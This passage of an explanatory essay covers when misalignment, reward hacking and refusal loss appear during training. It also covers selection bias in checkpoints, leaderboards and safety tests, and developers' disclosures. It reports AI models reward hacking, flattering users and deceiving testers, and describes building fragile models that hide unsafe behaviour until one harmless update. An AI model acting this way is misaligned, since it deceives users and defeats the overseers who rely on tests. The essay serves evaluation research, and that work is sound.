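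On the bad medical data, the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20 it had reached 31 on the mild version and 47 on the strong one. On the bad mathematical data it began to rise only at steps 160 to 186, and it stayed close to zero. With clean data it stayed near zero throughout. Each of the six datasets had only one run, so the range of 14 to 16 comes from two versions of the medical data and does not show how much the onset varies with the seed.

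Hallucination began to rise at step 2 on the medical data, and Park and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning. They put its lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But the evil score began to rise no later than step 16, at most 14 steps after hallucination did, so the reported lead cannot be the time between the two onsets.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found medical data more dangerous than code. All 12 of their models became significantly misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, on average by the time they had learned 39% of the task. This may be partly because their test questions are about harm and safety, which bad medical advice directly concerns. When a model becomes misaligned therefore depends on the test as well as the training.

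The way researchers count misaligned answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Under such a rule, a fall in alignment score from 31 to 29 is enough for a coherent answer to be counted as misaligned. If many answers cross the threshold at about the same time, the misalignment rate jumps even though each answer has changed only a little.

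Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but not all of the claims about it. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of the weight updates turned sharply when the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues found such a turn about 200 steps into the first stage of training but not in the later stages, and the turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

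Recovery at first seemed even more sudden, with 40 examples of good advice enough to realign the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. A sudden change between two checkpoints can therefore reflect a surface feature of the training data.

### Onset under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because a model can learn a bad behaviour only after it happens to produce that behaviour and is rewarded for it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for giving dangerous advice. They were testing whether earlier training could confine the resulting behaviour to one context. During mid-training, some copies of the model learned from documents about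 AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, marked by a special token. The researchers included this token in the prompts during reinforcement learning and left it out of the main tests.

Misalignment began at very different points in training depending on the seed, and the researchers warn that their average curves hide this. In an invented example, misalignment jumps from zero to 90% at step 50 in one run, step 100 in a second and step 150 in a third. The average rises to 30%, then 60%, then 90%, which looks gradual, but no run ever has a rate of 30% or 60%. A developer who relied on the average at step 75 would estimate a rate of 30%, when one model is at 90% and the other two are at zero.

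In a second set of runs, O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following precise formatting instructions. Unlike the model's safety behaviour, this skill improved steadily and at a similar pace in every run, so the average across runs was a fair description of each one.

The seed also affected whether the protection worked. Only one set of mid-training documents, which combined three kinds of bad behaviour, kept misalignment near the minimum with every seed. Misalignment spread beyond the quarantine context in at least one run with each of the other sets, and also with inoculation prompting, a simpler method in which the model is told to misbehave in the training prompt. A developer who tried one of these methods with only one seed could have got a good result by luck and concluded that the method was reliable.

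Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, also starts at different times in different runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with such flaws in *SimHack*. In most of these runs, the model could get full marks by writing the function that tests its own code. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw.

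They completed ten runs for each of eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. They then split each set of ten randomly in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Because both medians are noisy, a five-run median should be closer than that to the recipe's true median. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, a five-run median would typically be off by about 17%, and a single run's onset by about 31%.

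Testing the model before reinforcement learning was not enough to predict the onset. Some models that exploited the flaw more often at the start took longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half of their answers. The order of the problems had a large effect on the onset. Deng and colleagues used a simple simulator, fitted to earlier runs, to choose four promising orders. In real runs, the onset came 97% later on average with these than with four standard orders.

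The onset of reward hacking also depends on the flaw in the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which the grader had one of six known biases. It dates the onset to the first step at which use of the shortcut and the gap between the biased and clean rewards are both above their thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs and used the most common onset step. The onset still varied substantially between biases.

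Behaviour can also settle. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that each seed's rate of reward hacking hardly changed when runs on easy programming problems were extended from 400 to 800 steps. A test at step 400 would have described the model at step 800 well in that setting, but the researchers could know this only because they continued the runs.

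### A rise and fall during one run

The experiments so far rewarded bad behaviour or left a way for it to earn reward. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead tested 16 public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, whose reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 tasks, which offer opportunities for deception, evading shutdown and similar behaviour. Such behaviour is called instrumental because it could help an AI system pursue almost any goal. A judge decided whether each answer showed it.

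| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7% to 44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2% to 25.0% |
| Released model | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

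The peak at step 200 may be largely noise. It is only nine tasks above step 175 and is the highest of 13 intermediate checkpoints, so chance probably contributed. A second judge agreed with the first on 55% of the answers at that step, compared with 88% for the released model.

The evidence for the long decline is better. Between supervised fine-tuning and release, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at release. But there was only one run at each size, so the rate might have changed differently with another seed.

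Two checkpoints can have similar overall rates but fail on different tasks, as can repeated pretraining runs. The totals for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and the one at step 800 differed by only two tasks, but the verdicts differed on 22 of the 76 tasks.

Not every safety-relevant behaviour changes during reinforcement learning. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which pooled results over four seeds, the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned that someone might be testing them, either before reinforcement learning or at the end of it.

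### Equal refusal rates, different losses

In all these cases, repeated tests could at least track the change. But Lu and colleagues, whose experiment was cited earlier to illustrate hidden differences between base models, studied how much refusal a model will lose in later training, which a refusal test cannot measure.

The study's six branches were copies of OLMo 2 1B that shared their first 49 billion tokens of pretraining and differed only in the final 500 million. For those final tokens, one branch received ordinary web text and another received web text chosen with a different filter. Each of the other four received one kind of text: writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematical web text, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions.

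All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The same preference optimisation, on examples chosen for general helpfulness, then lowered these rates to about 57% and 64%.

Before preference optimisation, the branches matched closely but not exactly. The researchers compared the variation between the six branches with the variation between seeds within each branch. Their statistic was 3.3, slightly above 3.1, the value it would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone. This small mismatch can't explain the main result, because the safety branch started with the lower refusal rate and finished with the higher one.

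The pattern held with other kinds of later training and in a second model:

| Later training | Refusal lost, web branch (points) | Refusal lost, safety branch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference optimisation of another model, Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

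Both branches learned each reinforcement-learning task equally well, so a difference in learning does not explain why the safety branch kept more of its refusals. The weights of the two branches also changed by almost the same amount during preference optimisation.

The branches differ by design. A new seed would only shuffle the same text, so the last 500 million tokens of two ordinary runs would contain nearly the same mixture.

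The position of the safety text also mattered. The researchers trained two further branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Preference optimisation reduced refusal by an average of 21 points over three tests when the safety text came last, and by 36 points when it came first.

The effect nearly vanished when the final text was a tiny share of training. When the final text equalled 1% of the preceding pretraining, the safety branch lost 9.1 points less than the web branch on the full set of test prompts. At 0.1%, the difference was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. At about 0.01%, in a model that had already been trained on four trillion tokens, it was 0.5 points. The effect also almost disappeared when the early model's final text was cut to 0.01%, so the later model's longer training is not the only explanation.

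The effect of training documents probably depends on more than their share of the text. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens of documents about the quarantine mode, around 0.001% of their model's pretraining. After fine-tuning on risky advice, models that had learned from these documents gave misaligned answers on unrelated tests 17% of the time, compared with 41% for models that had not. The documents explained a token that was present throughout the fine-tuning, which may be why such a small share had a large effect.

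The safety branch mainly retained a general tendency to refuse. It kept more refusals than the other branch, but it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

### Behaviour that one update can reveal

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after an update. Under mild conditions, for a model that never gives a forbidden answer, there is another model that gives one after a single training step. The two models' outputs are identical before the update, so no number of questions can tell them apart. This holds for any choice of forbidden answers and any update data, even harmless data.

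The proof relies on the fact that different weights can perform the same calculation. A model with two weights shows the idea. Suppose that its output is the input multiplied by both weights, and that the first weight is a and the second is 1/a. The output always equals the input, whatever the value of a. Now train the model for one step to give the answer 2 for the input 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate η. The new output for the input 1 is

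(a + η/a) × (1/a + ηa) = 1 + ηa² + η/a² + η²

With η = 0.01, the output rises from 1 to 1.02 if a is 1, but from 1 to 2.00 if a is 10. The same update has a much larger effect on one of two models that behaved identically before it. Bakman and colleagues replace the single number a with a matrix, which lets an update on one subject change the answers on another. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights.

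The theorem shows only that such models exist. To build something similar, the researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to behave safely with their current weights but unsafely after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table shows the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after one step on different data. Dolly also contains general instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

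| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, made fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, made fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The fragile models passed the test before the update and failed it almost completely after one step on the Alpaca examples. The hidden behaviour was fairly specific to the kind of update, since a step on mathematics problems mostly did not trigger it. The construction failed when the learning rate was ten times lower, and the resulting models either did poorly on the tests from the start or did not change after the update.

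Unlike the models in the theorem, these fragile models do not give exactly the same outputs as safe ones, so a broader test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone building such a model could make sure it passes a known test by adding the test's questions to the training data.

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces this degree of fragility. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, calls this "not likely". They do think that milder forms may arise naturally, for example a model that becomes misaligned after several harmless updates.

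The results for the ordinary models in the experiment partly support both views. Llama barely changed after one step. Mistral lost between 4 and 7 points on AdvBench after a step on the data shown in the table, but almost nothing after a step on a different set of Alpaca examples. On the other two safety tests, it never lost more than 3 points. One harmless step can therefore lower an ordinary model's score on a particular test by a few points, far less than the fragile models lost.

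The larger changes in the other studies took more training, and most of them involved data or rewards that encouraged bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned only after at least 8 training steps, each with 128 examples of insecure code. Lu and colleagues' models are the most relevant to routine updates, because harmless later training that was part of a normal recipe reduced refusal by 24 to 32 points. None of these studies estimates how often a commercial model would change that much after a planned update. A developer can check a particular update by applying it to a copy of the model and repeating the tests. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only tests run before the weights change.

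## Choosing the best checkpoint or reporting the best run

A developer who has trained several runs or saved dozens of checkpoints usually releases only one set of weights, often the one with the highest test score. Some of that score is likely to be luck, so a model chosen because it scored well will tend to score lower on the next test. This bias is called the selection effect.

### How much the best of several runs gains by chance

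Suppose that n runs of a recipe are equally good, in the sense that their scores come from the same normal distribution. The best score is below some level x only if all n scores are. If the runs are independent,

P(best of n ≤ x) = P(one run ≤ x)ⁿ

For ten runs, this probability reaches one half when a single run has a 93.3% chance of scoring below x. That level is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten runs beats it half of the time. The average for the best run is slightly higher:

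expected best score = recipe mean + c × standard deviation

The factor c depends only on the number of runs. The table's last column uses the standard deviation of 0.87 points that Madaan and colleagues found between seeds on ARC-Challenge.

| Runs tried | c | Expected gain of the best run, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
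| 100 | 2.51 | 2.18 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, but even a gain of this size can decide a comparison. If a researcher compares the best of ten runs of a new method with one run of an equally good older method, the new method will look better ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

Choosing among late checkpoints of one run gives a smaller gain because they share the same run effect. The one-billion-parameter model of Heineman and colleagues had checkpoint noise of about 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge. If that noise is independent between checkpoints, choosing the best of 20 would add about 0.7 points. Averaging the last few checkpoints avoids the choice.

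### Real differences and luck

The best run may have scored well because its weights are better, or because of luck with the test questions or with randomly generated answers. Only the advantage from better weights will remain on new questions.

If both parts are normally distributed, the expected real advantage of a run is

real advantage = observed advantage × real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

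This is the formula for regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. For the best of ten runs on ARC-Challenge, where the average score was 39.7%, it gives these expected scores:

| Share of the variance that is real | Best run, as reported | Same weights, new questions | New run of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
| Half | 41.0% | 40.4% | 39.7% |
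| None | 41.0% | 39.7% | 39.7% |

A real difference therefore reflects the chosen weights but not the recipe, and sampling noise reflects neither. The last column never changes because another run of the recipe starts with new random draws.

How much of the difference between runs is real varies a lot. In Jordan's image classifiers, the real share was close to zero. On ARC-Challenge, independent errors on individual questions could explain the whole spread of 0.87 points. But when one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs failed to give usable answers to 41% of the Greek questions, the difference was real and it was sensible to avoid that run. Safety differences can also be real. In the jailbreak study described earlier, post-training seeds differed by more than chance on individual prompts could produce, so a developer who picked the most cautious of several seeds would probably get a model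 that refused more often.

*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) describes a training method that was selected for its results on five seeds and then did worse on new ones. The researchers trained agents to play GuanDan, a Chinese card game, and compared a standard method with two variants. They selected the better variant, which beat the standard method by 0.034 on the study's performance measure, although the 95% interval for that difference, −0.080 to 0.147, included zero. On five new seeds, the variant did worse than the standard method every time, by an average of 0.056.

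### Best-run reporting in research

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that the best score from a search depends on how many settings or seeds the researchers tried. They trained a neural text classifier and a simpler one with 50 random settings each. The simpler one had the higher expected best score for up to ten tries, after which the neural network did. For a well-known question-answering model, they estimated that a random search would need 55 tries, or 18 days on a GPU, to match the published score. The model's developers had not reported how many tries they used.

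They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing against a list of what researchers should report. None reported everything on the list, and only 10% gave the number of tries.

Some reported gains disappear when other researchers repeat the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed for generating answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because by Miller's formula independent random answers cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on a 30-question test.

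Even so, the noise is large enough to be mistaken for progress. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten tests. If that model were tested 20 times, its highest score would be expected to be about 37.7%. The best model that other developers had made from it with reinforcement learning averaged 37.0%.

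Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, testing each one ten times on AIME 2024 and ten times on AIME 2025, which has new problems. The table shows how much higher some of them scored than the models they started from.

| Model | Further training | Gain on AIME 2024, in points | Gain on AIME 2025, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 |
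| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Oat-Zero's and LIMR's gains on the AIME 2024 problems held up under repeated testing but did not extend to the 2025 problems, which Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting. This could result from choosing settings or checkpoints by their AIME 2024 score, or from training data that resembled those problems. The retests cannot separate these two causes.

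*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint affects results in reinforcement learning. Across 24 training configurations, choosing the best checkpoint instead of one from a fixed point in training raised scores by an average of 2.0 points for existing methods and 1.7 points for the paper's own. Choosing a checkpoint separately for each benchmark added another half a point. Not all of the gain is luck, because a run may have got worse by the fixed point. The main results held under every rule, but in several comparisons where methods were less than a point apart, the rule determined which one led. The paper notes that most other papers in the field do not specify their rule.

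The same bias arises when developers choose between prompts instead of weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, when they tested it on the same questions they had used to choose it than when they chose on one half of the questions and tested on the other. They also report larger biases, of up to 3.1 points on average, but the reference value for those gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so they include real differences in prompt quality.

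### Leaderboards and private variants

Ranking models on a leaderboard is also a form of selection. Even if every developer submits a single model, the top model's score is probably inflated by a favorable choice of questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. They measured how much higher each sample's top model scored on that sample than on all the tasks, then scaled the average difference down because the samples were smaller than the full benchmark.

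On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software engineering tasks, the top two of 173 entries both scored 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was inflated by 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the highest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they picked a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested it on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

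The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may still reflect real improvements, because each new leader replaced one whose score was probably inflated too, which cancels some of the bias. The correction doesn't cover models that developers tested but never submitted.

Those unseen models were the main issue in a dispute over the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 17-point lead over another should beat it about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

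*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many variants on the site and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the site.

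In an experiment on the effect of selection, two identical copies of a Cohere model entered under different names scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the leaderboard's operators now call themselves, replied that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise.

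The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula for the best of n, the first gain implies a standard deviation of 65 points between variants and the second implies 27, so the result depends mainly on the assumed spread. Arena also objected that the spread was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

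Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equal models would gain about 14 points by chance. The gain would be larger if the variants differed in quality, but Arena does not regard the extra gain as bias, because a benchmark is meant to find the best model. This is a fair defence if the developer releases the winning variant. It is weaker as a defence of the ranking, because a developer who tests 27 variants is more likely to find a strong one than an equally skilled developer who tests only one. Arena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for.

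Arena also argued that the bias fades as new votes come in. It does, but slowly if the old votes still count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release.

None of this helps if the developer releases different weights. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Chatbot Arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released for download. A Meta spokesperson said "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, according to a statement quoted by Gizmodo.

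ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company trained the Llama 4 models on test questions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions. Each score may then be accurate even though no single model achieved all of them.

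### A snapshot that passes a safety test

Selection can also hide a rare failure. Suppose that a snapshot does something dangerous in 1% of trials, and that a developer will release it only if it passes 200 trials without a failure. The chance that it passes is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, or about 13%

If the developer tests ten such snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁰ = 0.763, or about 76%

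The developer would then probably find a snapshot with a perfect record, although it would be no safer than the other nine. Over a million similar requests, that snapshot would fail about 10,000 times.

This calculation assumes that the 200 trials are independent and that the snapshots pass or fail independently of one another. If the developer reuses the same 200 prompts, snapshots from one run will tend to fail on the same ones, as the models that shared a pretraining run did in the jailbreak study. The chance that at least one of the ten snapshots passes is then between 13%, the chance for a single snapshot, and 76%, the chance for ten independent ones.

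How much evidence a pass still provides depends on whether the snapshots differ. Suppose first that they don't, so either all of the recipe's snapshots are safe or all of them fail 1% of the time. If only one snapshot is tested, a pass is 7.5 times as likely when the recipe is safe as when it is not (100% against 13%). If up to ten are tested, a report that one passed is only 1.3 times as likely (100% against 76%), which makes it very weak evidence of safety. But if the developer also discloses that earlier snapshots failed, those failures show that the recipe is not safe.

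Suppose instead that each snapshot independently has an even chance of being safe. A snapshot that passes then has an 88% chance of being safe, however many others the developer tested before it. In this case, testing many snapshots is a good way to find a safe one.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that included an alignment assessment, which examined whether the model had hidden goals or tended to deceive people. Anthropic had tested many snapshots during training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this weakened the evidence, because if developers use test results to guide training and stop when enough tests pass, any model they release will have passed, whether or not it is safe.

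He described two kinds of unsafe model that could pass the tests: one that recognises them and behaves well during them, and one that has learned to behave well in the tested situations but not in similar ones. He added that the released snapshot might just be the first to pass by luck, with the same tendencies as those that had failed.

Two of the assessment's authors replied, and one said they had not worked this way. Anthropic did train the model on some tested behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but the team had not iterated very hard against the alignment assessment. The assessment also relied on testers who adapted their approach as they went, rather than on a fixed set of questions. The author conceded that similar problems would still arise if a developer kept iterating until its best testers found nothing.

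The other author said the team had not kept any test back until the end, but when it had used one test heavily in training, it gave more weight to others. He also thought testing early snapshots had strengthened the evidence, because a deceptive model would very likely have failed to hide its deception at some point in its development.

Nostalgebraist's argument holds for any test that developers repeat until a snapshot passes. The size of the effect depends on how many attempts they made and how much they trained on the results. If the team made few attempts and trained little on the results, the effect was probably small, but outsiders had to trust the team's account because it did not publish the number of attempts. Changing the tests makes it harder for a model to learn particular answers but does not remove the bias from stopping at the first good result.

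The argument about early snapshots is also good, within limits. Suppose a deceptive model has a 10% chance of being detected at each snapshot. If the snapshots are independent, it has only a 12% chance of going undetected in all 20. But successive snapshots resemble each other, so the real probability is higher. The argument fails for a model that became deceptive late in training, or one that could already recognise tests when testing began. And if an early snapshot was detected and the developers trained the behaviour away, later clean results could mean that the model had only learned to hide it.

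The two sides were partly describing different uses of the same tests. Twenty snapshots that all pass are stronger evidence than one passing snapshot, but one pass after 19 failures is much weaker evidence, even if the final snapshot has the same perfect record in both cases. Readers need the results for every snapshot to know which happened.

The authors also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. One of them explained that Anthropic considered the release safe mainly because the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

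### Testing again after the choice

Choosing the model with one set of questions and reporting its score on another is a better remedy than giving up selection, because the last checkpoint is often not the best. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which the last checkpoint came first, or tied for first, in only 2 of 12 comparisons.

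The luck that helped a checkpoint get chosen does not carry over to a held-out test, so its expected score there is the true score of the chosen weights. But splitting one test in half to get held-out questions makes the score less precise, raising the standard error due to the choice of questions by about 40%. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to measure the selection bias by choosing a checkpoint on one half of the questions, scoring it on both halves, and comparing its gains.

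*PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, fixed its rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance. It picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a separate set of generated questions, then reported results on four benchmarks that shared no questions with that set.

A held-out test loses its value once someone acts on the result. If a model fails and the developer repairs it and repeats the test, the test has become part of the selection process. To avoid this, Nostalgebraist suggested keeping some tests for rare use, ideally once, when all other work is done.

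The remedy in the invented safety test is to run another 200 independent trials on the chosen snapshot. If ten snapshots each fail 1% of the time, the search still finds one with a perfect record in 76% of cases, but that snapshot passes all the new trials only 13% of the time. The chance of releasing a snapshot with two perfect records falls to about 10%, provided that the developer doesn't try another snapshot if the first one fails.

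Fresh tests of the chosen weights still do not describe the recipe. For that, researchers have to report all their runs, including the failures, so that readers can calculate the average and the spread. *Show Your Work* also recommends a curve that shows the expected best score for each number of tries. Its estimate uses the share of observed runs that score at or below each value v:

expected best of n = sum over v of v × [(share ≤ v)ⁿ − (share < v)ⁿ]

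Suppose three runs scored 70, 71 and 74. The expected score of one run is their average, 71.7. For the best of two runs, the formula weights the three scores by 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives 72.6. A reader with enough computing power for only two runs should expect a best score near 72.6 rather than 74.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. In the example, this happens because the formula can count the same run twice, as if it were two tries. If we use only pairs of different runs, the best scores are 71, 74 and 74, which average 73.0. The two methods nearly agree when there are many runs, but with only three, both give only a rough idea of how well the recipe performs.

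## What developers disclose about the snapshots they tested

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's results on capability and safety tests. Most of the scores describe the released model, as readers would expect, but some come from an earlier version, and a few come from whichever version scored highest.

### Results carried over to the release

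OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) discloses tests of two checkpoints of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One was a near-final checkpoint, and the other was the full version released on December 5, 2024. OpenAI tested the released version for disallowed content and resistance to jailbreaks. Outside red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, worked with the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI also used that checkpoint for its Preparedness evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

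OpenAI applied the earlier results to the release because, it said, both checkpoints had the same base model and differed only by incremental post-training, meant mainly to improve how o1 followed instructions and formats. This reasoning is more convincing for knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining, than for safety behaviour. Lu and colleagues found in small models that ordinary post-training can weaken refusals considerably. Running a few of the same tests on both checkpoints would have shown how much o1's scores had changed.

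### The previewed o3 and the released o3

Later that month OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, and announced that it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. No other model had reached 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

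Epoch suggested that the results might have differed because OpenAI used better software around the model or more computing per problem. OpenAI also apparently used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for everyday use and speed, so its benchmark results might differ from the preview's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview on its own puzzles, said the release was a different model, tuned for chat and products.

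The gap of about 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. But the later set may have been harder, and the two scores come from different conditions, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop came from different weights and how much from less computing. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, which suggests that computing mattered a good deal.

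### An update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT and already used by hundreds of millions of people. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. On April 28, OpenAI began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

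The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the new version before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But the tests OpenAI used to approve a release did not include one for sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' impressions.

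More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have reduced sampling noise without measuring the behaviour that caused the problem. The user trial may even have counted that behaviour in the model's favour, since people often like flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was not numerical. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an early trial to users who wanted to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates. Such announcements matter to anyone who relies on a published test, because OpenAI had, by its own count, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, all under the same name.

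### Highest scores and final snapshots

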